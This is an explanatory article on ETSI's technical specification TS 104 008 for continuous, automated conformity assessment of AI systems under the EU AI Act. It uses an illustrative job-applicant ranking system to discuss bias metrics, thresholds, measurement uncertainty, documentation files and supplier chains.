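# ETSI's specification for continuous auditing of AI systems (TS 104 008)

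## What the specification is and the problem it addresses

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) is a 44-page technical specification for checking whether an AI system meets the laws and standards that apply to it, and for repeating the check, mostly by machine, for as long as the system is in use. Its number is TS 104 008, and the first version, V1.1.1, is dated January 2026. The method has the same name as the document, which ETSI shortens to CABCA. The AI working group of ETSI's technical committee on Methods for Testing and Specification wrote the specification. The group had earlier produced reports on testing and documenting machine-learning systems, according to ETSI's *MTS AI Working Group*. A German research institute played a key role in drafting the specification, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems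 in accordance with the EU AI Act*.

ETSI (2026) announced the specification on 27 January, arguing that "traditional point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient" for AI. A point-in-time audit establishes conformity on one date, but AI systems change between audits, which may be far apart.

ETSI is a non-profit standards body for information and communication technology, based in Sophia Antipolis in the south of France. It is best known for the standards behind mobile telephony, from GSM to 5G. It has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, including companies, universities and governments. It is one of three bodies that the European Union recognises as European standards organisations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* names the other two as CEN and CENELEC.

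TS 104 008 is a technical specification, which ETSI's *Standards, Specifications and Reports* describes as the form for technical requirements that people need quickly. The committee that drafts a technical specification also approves it. A European Standard takes longer because, under ETSI's *Standards making process*, national standards bodies hold a public enquiry and then cast weighted national votes. TS 104 008 needed only one committee's approval, and nobody has a legal duty to follow it.

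### Conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is the process of determining whether a product, service or system meets specified requirements. It is much older than AI. For a toy, the requirement might be a limit on lead in the paint. A laboratory measures the lead to provide evidence, and someone judges whether the measurement is within the limit. If it is, the manufacturer signs a statement that the toy conforms.

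The assessor can be the supplier, a customer or an independent body. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes, describes how the international ISO/IEC 17000 series of standards organizes these roles. Both work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence and impartiality of independent assessors. Only an accredited independent body may issue a certificate.

AI requirements such as "robust" and "free of unwanted bias" have no universally accepted unit or test method, which makes them harder to check than a limit on lead. According to Kuch and Kirmes, the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place, but standards bodies and researchers have yet to agree on the measurements, including what quantity shows that a dataset is biased and which threshold makes a model robust.

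One way round this is to audit the organisation rather than the model. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation develops or uses AI. An auditor might check whether a company has a procedure for reviewing its training data and whether staff follow it. The company can pass without anyone measuring how often a particular model gives a wrong answer.

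ETSI writes that CABCA "targets the specificities of AI systems themselves", whereas quality management systems address the broad processes of development, deployment and governance. An organisation sets up CABCA separately for each system, though it can reuse parts for similar ones. It can then measure, for example, what share of an assistant's replies last month contained personal data.

Kuch and Kirmes would probably be wary of how far this can go. For complex models whose behaviour people cannot readily predict, they call management-system certification "the only trust anchor available", because it at least controls where the model runs and what goes in and out. ETSI, by contrast, lists among its basic assumptions that people can interpret the chosen standards and laws consistently, and turn them into metrics and tests, for any type of AI system. It does not argue for this assumption,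 though much of the method's worth depends on whether it holds.

### Why an audit goes out of date

An audit of an AI system can go out of date without anyone breaking a rule or making a mistake. For example, a company might sell software that ranks job applicants. In January an auditor examines the software and reports that it meets the requirements. In March the company retrains the model on newer applications, which changes its parameters and, to an unknown degree, its rankings. By June many applicants are writing their CVs with chatbots, so the model receives text unlike the text it was trained and tested on, a change engineers call drift. The January report no longer describes the system in use. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes the same problem in everyday practice, where security and risk teams often work from audit files that reflect how a system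 behaved months ago.

European law deals with part of this. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definition. It covers a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. (The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.)

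The March retraining may or may not qualify. To find out whether it affected compliance, the company has to measure compliance, which is much of the assessment the rule was meant to trigger. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, sets a lower threshold, a change that "may affect" compliance, but someone still has to judge whether the retraining meets it. June is harder to fit under the rule because the company has not changed the system. On an ordinary reading, there is no modification to assess, and only the separate duty to monitor the system after sale applies.

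The best argument for continuous auditing applies to systems that change or whose surroundings change. ETSI accepts that a one-time audit may suffice for static or slowly evolving systems. For other systems, it argues from the nature of machine learning and gives no figures on how often audited systems later fall out of conformity.

### The duties in the AI Act

ETSI built the specification around six articles of the AI Act that concern high-risk AI systems. The two main kinds are AI used in listed areas such as biometrics, education and employment, and AI that is, or serves as a safety component of, a product such as a machine or medical device for which EU law already requires outside assessment. Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment under the Act (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, 2026). The high-risk duties do not yet apply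 to many systems because an amending law of July 2026 moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

In brief, the provider of a high-risk system has to do the following:

- **Article 9:** manage risks throughout the system's life, and test it against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand.
- **Article 11:** keep technical documentation of the system.
- **Article 17:** run a quality management system.
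- **Article 43:** put the system through a conformity assessment.
- **Article 47:** draw up an EU declaration of conformity.
- **Article 72:** collect and analyse data on the system's performance after it is on the market.

The provider describes its risk management and its monitoring plan in the technical documentation, and includes the procedures for both in its quality management system. Together, the documentation and the quality management system are the evidence for the conformity assessment. If the assessment is successful, the provider makes the declaration of conformity and files a copy with the documentation. ETSI intends CABCA to keep this evidence current, so that an auditor who opens the file in June finds measurements from that month.

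None of the articles specifies how accurate or robust a system must be. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. These are European Standards that ETSI, CEN or CENELEC writes at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, high-risk systems that conform to it have a presumption of conformity under Article 40 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 40*). This means the law presumes that they meet only the requirements the standard covers. TS 104 008 is not a harmonised standard, so it brings no such presumption. ETSI treats harmonised standards as the best inputs for CABCA because they may contain the test methods and numerical thresholds that the Act leaves out.

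### The method in outline

CABCA has a preparatory step (A0) and five phases (A1 to A5). In scoping (A0), the organisation gathers all the requirements that one AI system has to meet into a single document, the Conformity Specification. In operationalization (A1), it translates those requirements into metrics, sets thresholds for most of them and programs the measurements. Interested parties review and approve this translation before the assessment begins. The remaining phases repeat in rounds. Software gathers evidence from logs, model files and data samples and computes the metrics (A2), compares them with the thresholds and links any failure to the requirement concerned (A3), and issues a report with an updated conformity status (A4). People then fix what failed, and the next round of measurement shows whether the fix worked (A5). A scheduled date, a new version of the model or a sign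 of drift can start a round. For the hiring software, the March retraining would have started one on the day the new model went live. The June change would also have started one if someone had chosen a metric that registers it.

ETSI compares these phases with an ordinary audit under ISO 19011, the international guideline on auditing management systems. In such an audit, the auditor interviews staff, observes, reads documents, then weighs the evidence and writes a report. The phases match fairly well. But in CABCA a program compares the measurements with the thresholds, so people do most of the judging earlier, when they decide which quantity stands for a legal requirement and how much of it is acceptable. A badly chosen threshold would then produce the same wrong result in every assessment, even if each one was fully documented.

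The scope of those requirements also differs from the Act's. In the Act, conformity assessment means demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils a specific set of legal requirements. An organisation using CABCA may add other laws, international standards, its own policies and its customers' demands, and it may apply the method to a system that is not high-risk. A status of "conformant" therefore means that the system meets the requirements in its own Conformity Specification, which may or may not include those of the AI Act.

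ETSI presents continuous assessment as an effective way to meet the Act's intent "rather than being an explicitly mandated mechanism itself". It is right that the Act does not require continuous assessment, and it predicts that future harmonised standards probably will. The Act's wording partly supports ETSI's approach. Article 9 describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process", and Article 72 calls for data that let the provider evaluate "continuous compliance". But neither article prescribes automation or a frequency, and Article 72 requires only monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks. A provider of a simple, stable system might well satisfy both articles by having staff review complaints and a sample of logs every quarter.

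### What an organisation needs before it starts

Clause 5.2 of the specification states the prerequisites as requirements, using "shall". The organisation must have up-to-date knowledge of the rules for its systems, how standards relate to those rules, and each system's risk class under the Act. It must also gather the results of earlier evaluations, including the faults found and the corrections that followed, and run an AI literacy programme for the people who build, operate and oversee its systems.

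The organisation also needs someone who can turn legal and ethical requirements into machine-readable metrics, which takes knowledge of both auditing and AI. Staff must know the system's algorithms, data management, training and architecture in depth. The organisation needs infrastructure that can continuously monitor the system, collect and process the evidence, and analyse it automatically. Each assessed system must have named risk owners with the authority to allocate resources and to accept or reduce risks, so that someone can act when a metric fails. The organisation records their names alongside the system's conformity status.

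According to its scope clause, the specification applies to all types of organisations, but clause 5.2 narrows that considerably in practice. A bank or a large manufacturer of medical devices probably already has most of what the clause requires, including a compliance department and engineers with established MLOps (the practices and tools for building, deploying and maintaining machine-learning models). Such engineers tend to log inputs, track model versions and test every release already, so CABCA would mostly connect existing data to legal requirements. A ten-person firm with one hiring tool has to meet the same requirements, because clause 5.2 has no lighter tier for small organisations. By contrast, the July 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act simplify documentation duties for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

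The demand for in-depth knowledge is also a problem for a company whose product uses another company's model over the internet. The company can record the model's inputs and outputs but usually cannot inspect its training data or parameters. ETSI's solution is for the supplier to assess its own component and let the buyer's software query the result, which works only if suppliers are willing to do this.

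## Turning legal requirements into metrics a machine can check

EU equal-treatment law bans even apparently neutral recruitment practices if they put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them. A program can check a hiring system against that rule only after people decide which of the system's outputs to count, over what period, and how large a gap between women and men amounts to a disadvantage. In CABCA, they decide this during scoping (A0) and operationalization (A1), which clauses 7 and 8 cover. The example for both steps is the software that ranks job applicants, with illustrative figures.

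### Gathering and ranking the requirements

ETSI lists more than a dozen kinds of source for scoping, including legislation, standards, industry guidelines, internal policies, vendor agreements and ethical principles. The company with the hiring software might collect four documents. Equal-treatment law bans the disadvantage itself. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider to examine its training, validation and testing data for possible biases. A contract with a large customer requires a monthly figure on how many women the software shortlists. The company's privacy policy forbids staff to record an applicant's sex.

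The privacy policy conflicts with the other documents because testing for bias against women requires knowing which applicants are women. ETSI resolves such conflicts by ranking binding law above harmonised standards, and harmonised standards above industry practice and internal policy, so here the company has to change its privacy policy. The ranking omits contracts and international standards that are not harmonised, such as ISO/IEC 42001. This rarely matters when a customer wants more than the law requires, because the company can satisfy both. If a contract and a harmonised standard require different test methods, the company has to resolve the conflict itself.

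Harmonised standards, the most likely source of a ready-made metric, are only starting to appear. The first one for high-risk AI, EN 18286, covers quality management, not the measurement of bias. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The AI Act's rules for hiring systems apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. ETSI does not say how to rank a law that exists but does not yet apply. A company building its measurements now would be sensible to treat such a law as binding.

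A source document must also meet six criteria before the organisation includes it. People must be able to translate it into practical steps, take or derive metrics from it, and audit parts of it continuously. It must also have some recognised authority in its industry, have clear terms of use, and cover the essential aspects of the relevant quality goals.

These tests can conflict. For example, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. If nobody at the company can find a metric for "effectively", Article 14 fails the test on metrics, but leaving it out means that the Conformity Specification no longer covers an essential requirement. ETSI does not say which test takes priority. Article 14 will bind the company either way, so if the company leaves it out, it needs another way to show that it complies.

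Requirements that pass go into the Conformity Specification, where the organisation gives each one a unique identifier, sorts it by lifecycle phase and area of risk, and marks how critical it is.

### From quality dimension to requirement

Operationalization starts by sorting the requirements into quality dimensions. ETSI requires at least four: avoidance of unwanted bias, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Each dimension must be divisible into parts that can be assessed separately, traceable to its source, usable for deriving measurable requirements, and adaptable as technology or the business changes. The rule about women and men falls under unwanted bias, whose parts include sex, age and ethnic origin.

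The organisation then identifies the risks under each dimension. For example, the software might rank women below equally suitable men because it learned from past hiring decisions, or it might rank older applicants lower. The organisation must document each risk with reference to the Conformity Specification and address it with at least one requirement or mitigation. Anyone reading the file later must be able to trace a mitigation back to the risk and the source behind it.

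An accepted risk is the exception, because it drops out of the assessment. The named risk owner might accept the age risk, perhaps because the company holds no dates of birth. The risk stays on record, but no metric covers it, so the software can be rated "conformant" every month while ranking older applicants lower. ETSI covers acceptance in one sentence, without limiting which risks an owner may accept or requiring a criterion for accepting them. EU law bans age discrimination in employment whatever the owner decides, and Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, propose a file format for AI compliance with a field that states when a remaining risk is acceptable. ETSI's specification would be better if it required something similar.

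To address the risk to women, the company now writes a requirement that the software must not shortlist women at a substantially lower rate than men. ETSI says a requirement must be clear, relevant to the system's intended purpose, linked to at least one metric, and traceable to its risk and source. It must also state how often the assessment takes place, for example monthly and whenever the company deploys a new model. If the metric has a threshold, the organisation must justify that threshold by the system's intended use and the setting where people use it, and refer to the system's risk class.

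"Substantially" does not yet pass the test of clarity. It will do so only when the company has chosen a metric and a threshold.

### Choosing the metric and the threshold

A metric needs a precise definition, a unit, a direct connection to its requirement and a practical way to measure it. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which classifies the ways AI systems fall short of the AI Act, gives an example of a metric without that connection. The example is root-mean-square error, which measures how far numerical predictions are from the actual values, applied to a system that generates text.

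Several metrics pass these tests for the hiring software, and neither equal-treatment law nor the AI Act specifies which one to use or whether to count rankings, shortlists or final hires. Suppose the company counts shortlists. In one month, 400 women and 600 men apply, and the software shortlists 60 women (15%) and 120 men (20%). Recruiters later judge that 100 of the female applicants and 200 of the male applicants were qualified. The software had shortlisted half of the qualified women and half of the qualified men.

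| Metric | Calculation | Result | Illustrative threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of shortlisting rates | 15% ÷ 20% | 0.75 | at least 0.80 | Fail |
| Difference in shortlisting rates | 20% − 15% | 5 points | at most 10 points | Pass |
| Ratio of rates among qualified applicants | 50% ÷ 50% | 1.00 | at least 0.80 | Pass |

The same month's shortlists fail one metric and pass two. The difference in rates is a weak metric when the software shortlists few people. For example, rates of 1% for women and 3% for men are only 2 points apart, though men are three times as likely to be shortlisted. The comparison among qualified applicants comes closest to what most people mean by fair treatment, but it relies on the recruiters' judgement of who is qualified. If they undervalue women, the metric will hide the bias it should detect. The plain ratio doesn't depend on that judgement, but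 the software can fail it simply because a smaller share of the women than of the men who applied that month were qualified.

The company could run a test instead of counting past decisions. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, tested an advisory chatbot by sending it 500 queries that differed only in the user's implied age, income, origin or sex. They compared eight features of the answers, such as how cautious the advice was, and found that three depended significantly on these traits. In hiring, the company could submit each CV twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. This isolates the effect of the name, but it misses bias that works through other clues, such as a gap in employment for parental leave. Paul and Nandy accept that their test likewise misses any bias that the eight features do not measure.

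If the company chooses the plain ratio, it still has to justify the threshold of 0.80. The figure comes from the "four-fifths rule", a 1978 guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues use it in a sample file for a credit-scoring system, where the justification field contains only the rule's name and year. That would probably not satisfy ETSI's test, because citing an American employment guideline does not explain why the number suits credit decisions in Europe. The same system has a threshold of 0.50 for age, which shows how much freedom a provider has to set its own.

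ETSI gives a hiring AI "free from gender bias" as an example of a fairness requirement. The company needs to allow some deviation from a ratio of exactly 1, although the requirement might allow none if read literally, because even software that treats women and men alike would seldom produce exactly equal rates in a given month. How much deviation to allow is open to argument.

Paul and Nandy offer a way to make that argument explicit. They devised it for robustness, where the Act asks only for "appropriate levels", but it works for other metrics too:

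threshold = the higher of (floor) and (baseline − tolerated loss)

The baseline is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The floor comes from a published benchmark or, where one exists, a harmonised standard. If the hiring software had a ratio of 0.92 before release and the company tolerates a loss of 0.05, the threshold is 0.87, which is stricter than a floor of 0.80. The company records the baseline, tolerated loss and floor with their sources so that an assessor can dispute them. The baseline is the weak point because a provider that claims a low level gets a low threshold, and only the floor limits how low it can go.

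A threshold can also be missing or incomplete. ETSI's wording allows for metrics without one. *ComplianceAtlas* counts a metric as a gap in compliance if it has no absolute threshold or only a relative target such as "better than baseline". Knoblauch (2023), one of the method's developers, used a relative target in an early presentation, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*. The goal was to make a system that classifies vehicles for traffic management 10% more resilient to attacks. A very fragile system could meet that goal and still be easy to attack.

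Experts make these choices, and they can disagree. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method, in which one side selects the measurements and the other verifies them. Normally the provider's experts select and the auditor verifies. In the paper's worked example, a business needs accurate customer data, so it requires that 95% of its records be complete and correctly formatted. A good auditor might notice that a correctly formatted address can still be wrong, so the metric is easier to meet than the requirement. The paper also gives no reason for choosing 95%. Knoblauch's presentation lists among the method's limitations that operationalization "can be subjective" and that some aspects of quality are not measurable, a problem discussed in a later section.

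### Making the measurement

The measurement is the procedure that produces the number. ETSI wants both the procedure and the collection of results to be highly automated. The result must have the same unit as the metric, and the organisation must state how long it will keep the results as evidence. For the hiring software, a script could run on the first day of each month, calculate the shortlisting rate for each sex from the system's logs, and divide one rate by the other.

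Even a script this simple can give different results. In the credit-scoring test by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, the results table gives a gender ratio of 0.818, just above the 0.80 threshold, but the breakdown by sex gives 0.787, just below it. The paper does not explain the difference, which may come from using a different part of the data or a different definition of the favourable outcome. To get consistent results, an organisation has to specify in advance which data and which definition it will use.

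ETSI also requires the organisation to identify known sources of uncertainty, including randomness in the AI system and in the testing tools. It recommends quantifying the variation, for example with a confidence interval, or documenting it another way. For the month in the example, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.57 to just under 1.00, so the data are consistent with a true ratio far below the threshold or well above it. At the same rates, the company would need a little over 19,000 applicants before the whole interval fell below 0.80. The problem is worse for a small employer, where shortlisting one more person can change the result. With 40 women and 60 men applying, and 12 of the men shortlisted, the software fails if it shortlists 6 women (0.75) and passes if it shortlists 7 (0.88).

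The company then has to decide what to compare with the threshold. If it requires the whole interval to lie above 0.80, software that treats everyone alike will often fail for lack of data. If it fails the software only when the whole interval lies below 0.80, a small employer's system will almost never fail. Neither ETSI nor the law gives a rule for this. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) points out that the AI Act doesn't specify how much confidence a claim of conformity requires, or how long the claim holds.

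The script also needs each applicant's sex, which many CVs omit. The company can ask applicants, but some will decline. EU data-protection law is much stricter about traits such as ethnic origin or disability, though Orrick notes that the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act extend the legal basis for some processing of data to detect bias.

Alternatively, the company could use a small AI model to guess sex from first names. ETSI requires the account of uncertainty to explicitly cover any AI in the testing tool, because that AI's errors can decide whether the software passes. Suppose the name model gets 15% of women and 15% of men wrong, regardless of whether the software shortlisted them. Some men are then counted as women and some women as men, so the two groups' shortlisting rates look closer than they are. These errors raise the measured ratio from 0.75 to 0.82, which is enough for the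 software to pass.

The problem grows when AI also does the judging. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes monitoring compliance in production with a panel of language models that score a system's behaviour on transparency, robustness and accessibility. Under ETSI's test, an organisation using such a panel would have to document how often the models score wrongly, which probably means having people check a sample of the scores.

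The company also uses the measurement results to revise the earlier steps. If the ratio swings between 0.6 and 1.1 from month to month because few people apply, it should reconsider the metric or calculate the ratio over a longer period.

### One file for people and software

The organisation records all these decisions in the Operationalization Specification. ETSI wants a single structured record that serves two purposes. Assessment software reads it directly as a configuration file, and a program also turns it into documentation for people. In ETSI's examples the record consists of five linked items. For the hiring software they might look like this:

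| Item | Name | Assessor | Main content | Links to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity Specification | CS-BIAS | Compliance | No disadvantage for either sex; equal-treatment law and AI Act, Article 10 | – |
| Quality Dimensions | QD-BIAS | Compliance | Avoidance of unwanted bias | – |
| Requirement | R-WOMEN | Compliance | No substantially lower shortlisting rate for women; Frequency: monthly and at each deployment | CS-BIAS, QD-BIAS |
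| Metric | M-RATIO | Quality engineering | Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's; unit: ratio; threshold: at least 0.80 | R-WOMEN |
| Measurement | MEAS-RATIO | MLOps team | Count from shortlisting logs; keep results for one year | M-RATIO |

Every item has a Name, an Assessor (the team responsible for it), a comment and a confidentiality mark. Items refer to each other by Name, so an auditor can trace a failed result in MEAS-RATIO up through M-RATIO and R-WOMEN to the law in CS-BIAS. The AssessmentInterface field holds an address where people or software can find the item or run the measurement. Frequency sets how often an assessment takes place, and in ETSI's examples only the Requirement has it.

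The five items do not include the risk. ETSI requires traceability through risks in both its account of operationalization and its documentation rules, but neither its examples nor its description of the structure has an item for them. An auditor who follows the links cannot see which risk led to R-WOMEN, or that the company accepted the risk about age. The list of items is open, so an organisation can add one for risks. The format of Cilla Ugarte and colleagues already has fields that link each check to a numbered risk and its treatment.

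The idea behind the double use comes from ETSI's *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (2025), which distinguishes the thing being documented, called a documentation item, from the document about it. M-RATIO is one item, whether an auditor reads about it in a table or a program loads it. In many companies, compliance staff keep the written description of a test while engineers keep its settings, and over time the two diverge. With a single file, an engineer who lowers the threshold to 0.75 also changes what the auditor reads. However, the file only names the method of measurement, and the code is stored elsewhere. An engineer could change the script to ignore withdrawn applications, which would alter the ratio without changing the file. ETSI requires version control for all such material, so the change would be recorded, but the auditor would have to look for it.

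For two companies' tools to exchange such files, they need a schema, a formal definition of the fields and their permitted values that a program can check a file against. ETSI requires every organisation to base its record on a "formal documentation model" and supplies field names and a diagram, but it publishes no schema and prescribes no file format. Its examples are printed tables, and one of them writes the same threshold as "0,5 %" in one place and "0.5%" in another. A program may reject or misread one of these. Two providers can therefore both follow the specification and still be unable to load each other's files. An auditor with ten clients may need ten converters, and a company that changes its assessment software may have to rewrite its files.

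Computer security has had a common format for some time. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language, or OSCAL, comes from the US standards institute NIST, which publishes a schema for it. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues add 16 properties to OSCAL for use with AI. Where ETSI's example puts "<= 0,5 %" into one field, their format has separate properties for the metric, the comparison and the number, which makes a file easier for a program to read. They confirmed that their tool's results fit NIST's schema. (Cilla Ugarte founded the company that develops the tool.)

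Two tools could still apply a file differently after it passes such a check. According to the paper, software ignores properties it does not recognise, so another vendor's tool could accept the file and skip the threshold. A schema also does not define how to calculate a metric, so two tools that both load "disparate impact" could count different applicants. Exchange would work properly only if the tools also shared definitions of the metrics, and ETSI has published neither a schema nor a shared list of metrics. Publishing both seems the most practical improvement for a second version.

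### Products built on another company's model

Suppose the hiring software does not contain its own model. It sends each CV to a large language model that another company runs, receives a score and ranks the applicants by score. ETSI calls its solution for such products nested operationalization. For the hiring company it would work like this:

1. The supplier assesses its model under CABCA, with its own Conformity Specification, metrics and thresholds.
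2. It makes the results available at an AssessmentInterface that other companies' software can query.
3. The hiring company adds a measurement to its own file. Instead of counting entries in a log, this measurement asks the supplier's interface for the current result on, for example, bias in the training data.
4. The hiring company sets a threshold for the answer, such as "conformant, in a report no more than 30 days old". Its software then treats the answer like any other measured value.

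The supplier can do the same with a company that sells it data, and so on down the supply chain. ETSI calls this a "chain of assurance", in which each company is responsible for its own part.

The hiring company should check the supplier's answer closely. "Conformant" refers to the supplier's own Conformity Specification, which may not mention hiring. The supplier's bias tests may use English text while the CVs are in German. The query should also ask for the model's version number, to confirm that the answer applies to the version the product uses. ETSI does not specify whether the software should report a failure, reuse the last answer or leave the result open if the interface fails to respond, so the hiring company has to decide in advance.

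The product can also be unfair even if the model passes every test. The hiring company writes the instructions that tell the model what to look for and chooses the score an applicant needs, and either can put women at a disadvantage. So the company still has to measure the shortlisting ratio for the whole product, which it can do without the supplier's help because it holds the applications and the shortlists. The nested query is mainly useful for things nobody can observe from outside, above all the training data.

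If the supplier exposes no such interface, nested operationalization stops there, and ETSI describes no substitute. One option is for the hiring company to test the model itself. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues did this with a model that marks organs in CT scans, downloading the finished model and setting up checks of its accuracy for patients of different ages and sexes. A company that can reach a model only over the internet can run similar tests on its inputs and outputs.

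It can also rely on the supplier's documents. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as most large language models, to publish a summary of their training data (Article 53), and it calls for a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers (Article 25). Paul and Nandy automatically check whether the summary exists in machine-readable form. In their chatbot case, the model's supplier had published one, so the check passed. The fault lay in data that the chatbot's operator controlled. The operator had fine-tuned the model on 42,000 examples and could name the source of only 67% of them. The check helped establish who was responsible for what, but the existence of a summary doesn't show whether the training data disadvantage women. To find that out, the hiring company could use the written agreement to demand test results if it has the bargaining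 power, which a small firm buying from a very large one probably lacks.

If the company cannot answer the question from tests or documents, it has a requirement without a measurement, which the specification does not allow. It can change supplier, or its risk owner can accept the risk. Accepting the risk is much cheaper, and it removes the training data from the assessment.

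## The assessment cycle, from trigger to change of status

Once the interested parties have approved the Operationalization Specification, software can use it to assess the system repeatedly. ETSI defines an assessment cycle as one complete update of the conformity status, including the measurement, the collection of evidence and the report. This section continues the example of software that ranks job applicants, and the figures are again illustrative.

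### What starts a cycle

Each cycle needs at least one trigger that the provider has defined in advance. Some triggers are planned, such as a calendar date or an update to the system. Others are events, such as significant drift, falling performance or a security anomaly. The hiring company might run a cycle on the first day of each month, with every new model, and whenever incoming CVs differ too much from those in the training data.

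Clause 9.1 calls for an assessment every time the provider deploys a new model. Clause 6.1 refers more broadly to "system updates", which matters if the hiring software sends CVs to another company's model. The hiring company can then change every applicant's score by rewriting its instructions to that model, without deploying a new one, so it should treat new instructions as a trigger too. ETSI does not require a model to pass the assessment before release, so the company could put a faulty model into use and learn about the fault from the report, unless it runs the cycle on a test copy first.

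An event can start a cycle only if a person or program detects it. Unless a program compares incoming CVs with the training data between cycles, nobody will know that they have drifted. ETSI calls evidence gathering "ongoing" but also places it after the trigger, so it is unclear where this monitoring belongs. It is probably most practical to run a few lightweight checks continuously and start a full assessment when one of them reaches a limit. The provider has to choose that limit, because ETSI does not define "significant" drift.

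### From evidence to report and repair

Every trigger leads to the same steps, and each phase uses the output of the one before.

| Phase | Input | Output | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2: evidence gathering and measurement | Logs, model files, data samples | Measurement Results | The script calculates a ratio of 0.75 |
| A3: analysis | Measurement Results, thresholds | Analysed Findings | 0.75 is below 0.80, so R-WOMEN fails |
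| A4: reporting | Analysed Findings | Assessment Report with evidence | The report links the failure to equal-treatment law and updates the status |
| A5: follow-up | Assessment Report, change of status | Corrective action, possibly a new cycle | Engineers retrain the model, and the next cycle measures it |

After A4, the report goes to either the provider itself or an outside body to be judged. It must map each result to the relevant part of the Conformity Specification and indicate how far the system satisfies that part.

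The evidence for A2 comes from development as well as operation. ETSI distinguishes artifacts that a program can simply parse, meaning that it reads the value straight from the file, from those that need a test suite, which runs the system on prepared inputs and checks the outputs. It does not say which sources belong in which group, but their nature mostly settles the matter:

| Evidence | Stage | Likely way to measure it |
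|---|---|---|
| Log files, configuration files | Both | Parse |
| Model weights (the learned parameters) | Both | Parse to identify the version; test suite for behaviour |
| Samples of training data | Development | Parse for missing entries and group sizes; further checks for wrong labels |
| Code | Development | Parse for the version; test suite for behaviour |
| Hyperparameters (the settings that govern training) | Development | Parse |
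| Results of earlier tests | Development | Parse |
| Inference data (inputs and outputs in use) | Operation | Parse for counts and rates; further checks for correctness |
| Performance figures, security certificates and logs | Operation | Parse |
| Incident reports | Operation | Parse for numbers and dates; people read the content |
| Change logs | Operation | Parse |

Parsing takes little enough computation to repeat every hour, but it works only when the answer is already in a file. For example, a program can confirm that the loaded model is the one the company tested by comparing digital fingerprints of their weights. The company can't tell from millions of weights whether the software treats women fairly, so it has to run the model to learn how it behaves.

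This is a problem in the hiring example, where the measurement counts shortlists from the logs. Suppose a retrained model goes live on 21 March. The deployment triggers a cycle that day, but the logs contain only the old model's decisions, so the cycle measures the wrong model. If the old model had a ratio of 0.92 and the new one has 0.65, the measurement on 1 April covers 20 days of the old model and 11 of the new. If the number of applicants is steady, the result is about 0.82, which passes. The failure appears only on 1 May, almost six weeks after the new model went live. To catch the failure in March, the company needs a second measurement that runs the new model on stored applications.

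### The cycle beside a traditional audit

For its comparison, ETSI uses the 2018 edition of ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems*, which covers audits of how an organisation runs itself. The guidelines allow for other kinds of audit if the auditors have the specific competence needed. The comparison is therefore more about the order of the work than about what is audited.

| Traditional audit | CABCA | What happens to the auditor's judgement |
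|---|---|---|
| Identify the requirements for this audit | A0: keep a standing Conformity Specification | People still decide which requirements apply |
| Plan the audit around the risks | A1: choose metrics, thresholds and measurements | People judge, but before any evidence arrives |
| Interview, observe and read documents | A2: run programmed measurements | A fixed procedure replaces the choice of whom to ask and what to sample |
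| Evaluate the evidence and record findings | A3: compare results with thresholds | A fixed threshold replaces the evaluation |
| Agree conclusions and write the report | A4: generate the report and status | A program compiles the report |
| Verify that corrective action worked | A5: measure again in the next cycle | A new result replaces the auditor's check |

Under ISO's guidelines, auditors use professional judgement to decide how far to rely on information that is hard to verify. They can grade a failure, for example as minor or major, and should discuss it with the organisation, recording any unresolved disagreement in the report. The audit team also meets before the closing meeting to agree its conclusions, "taking into account the uncertainty inherent in the audit process". None of CABCA's phases includes such a team meeting. People review the finished report, but only after the program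 has turned each measurement into a pass or a fail.

A good auditor can also notice things that nobody planned to look for. An auditor interviewing recruiters might learn that they ignore the shortlist for senior posts and choose candidates by hand. The shortlisting ratio is then a poor guide to who gets those jobs, but a script that counts log entries will report the same ratio whether or not recruiters use the shortlist. ISO asks auditors to report concerns outside the scope of the audit and to take account of new circumstances.

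The script, however, can count every application, and it applies the same rule throughout the year. An audit examines only a sample, and ISO wants the audit report to warn readers of this and that the sample may not be representative. The automated check is probably better evidence than an auditor's sample for a quantity that a company can define well and count completely, but the interview is hard to replace for anything that depends on how people use the system.

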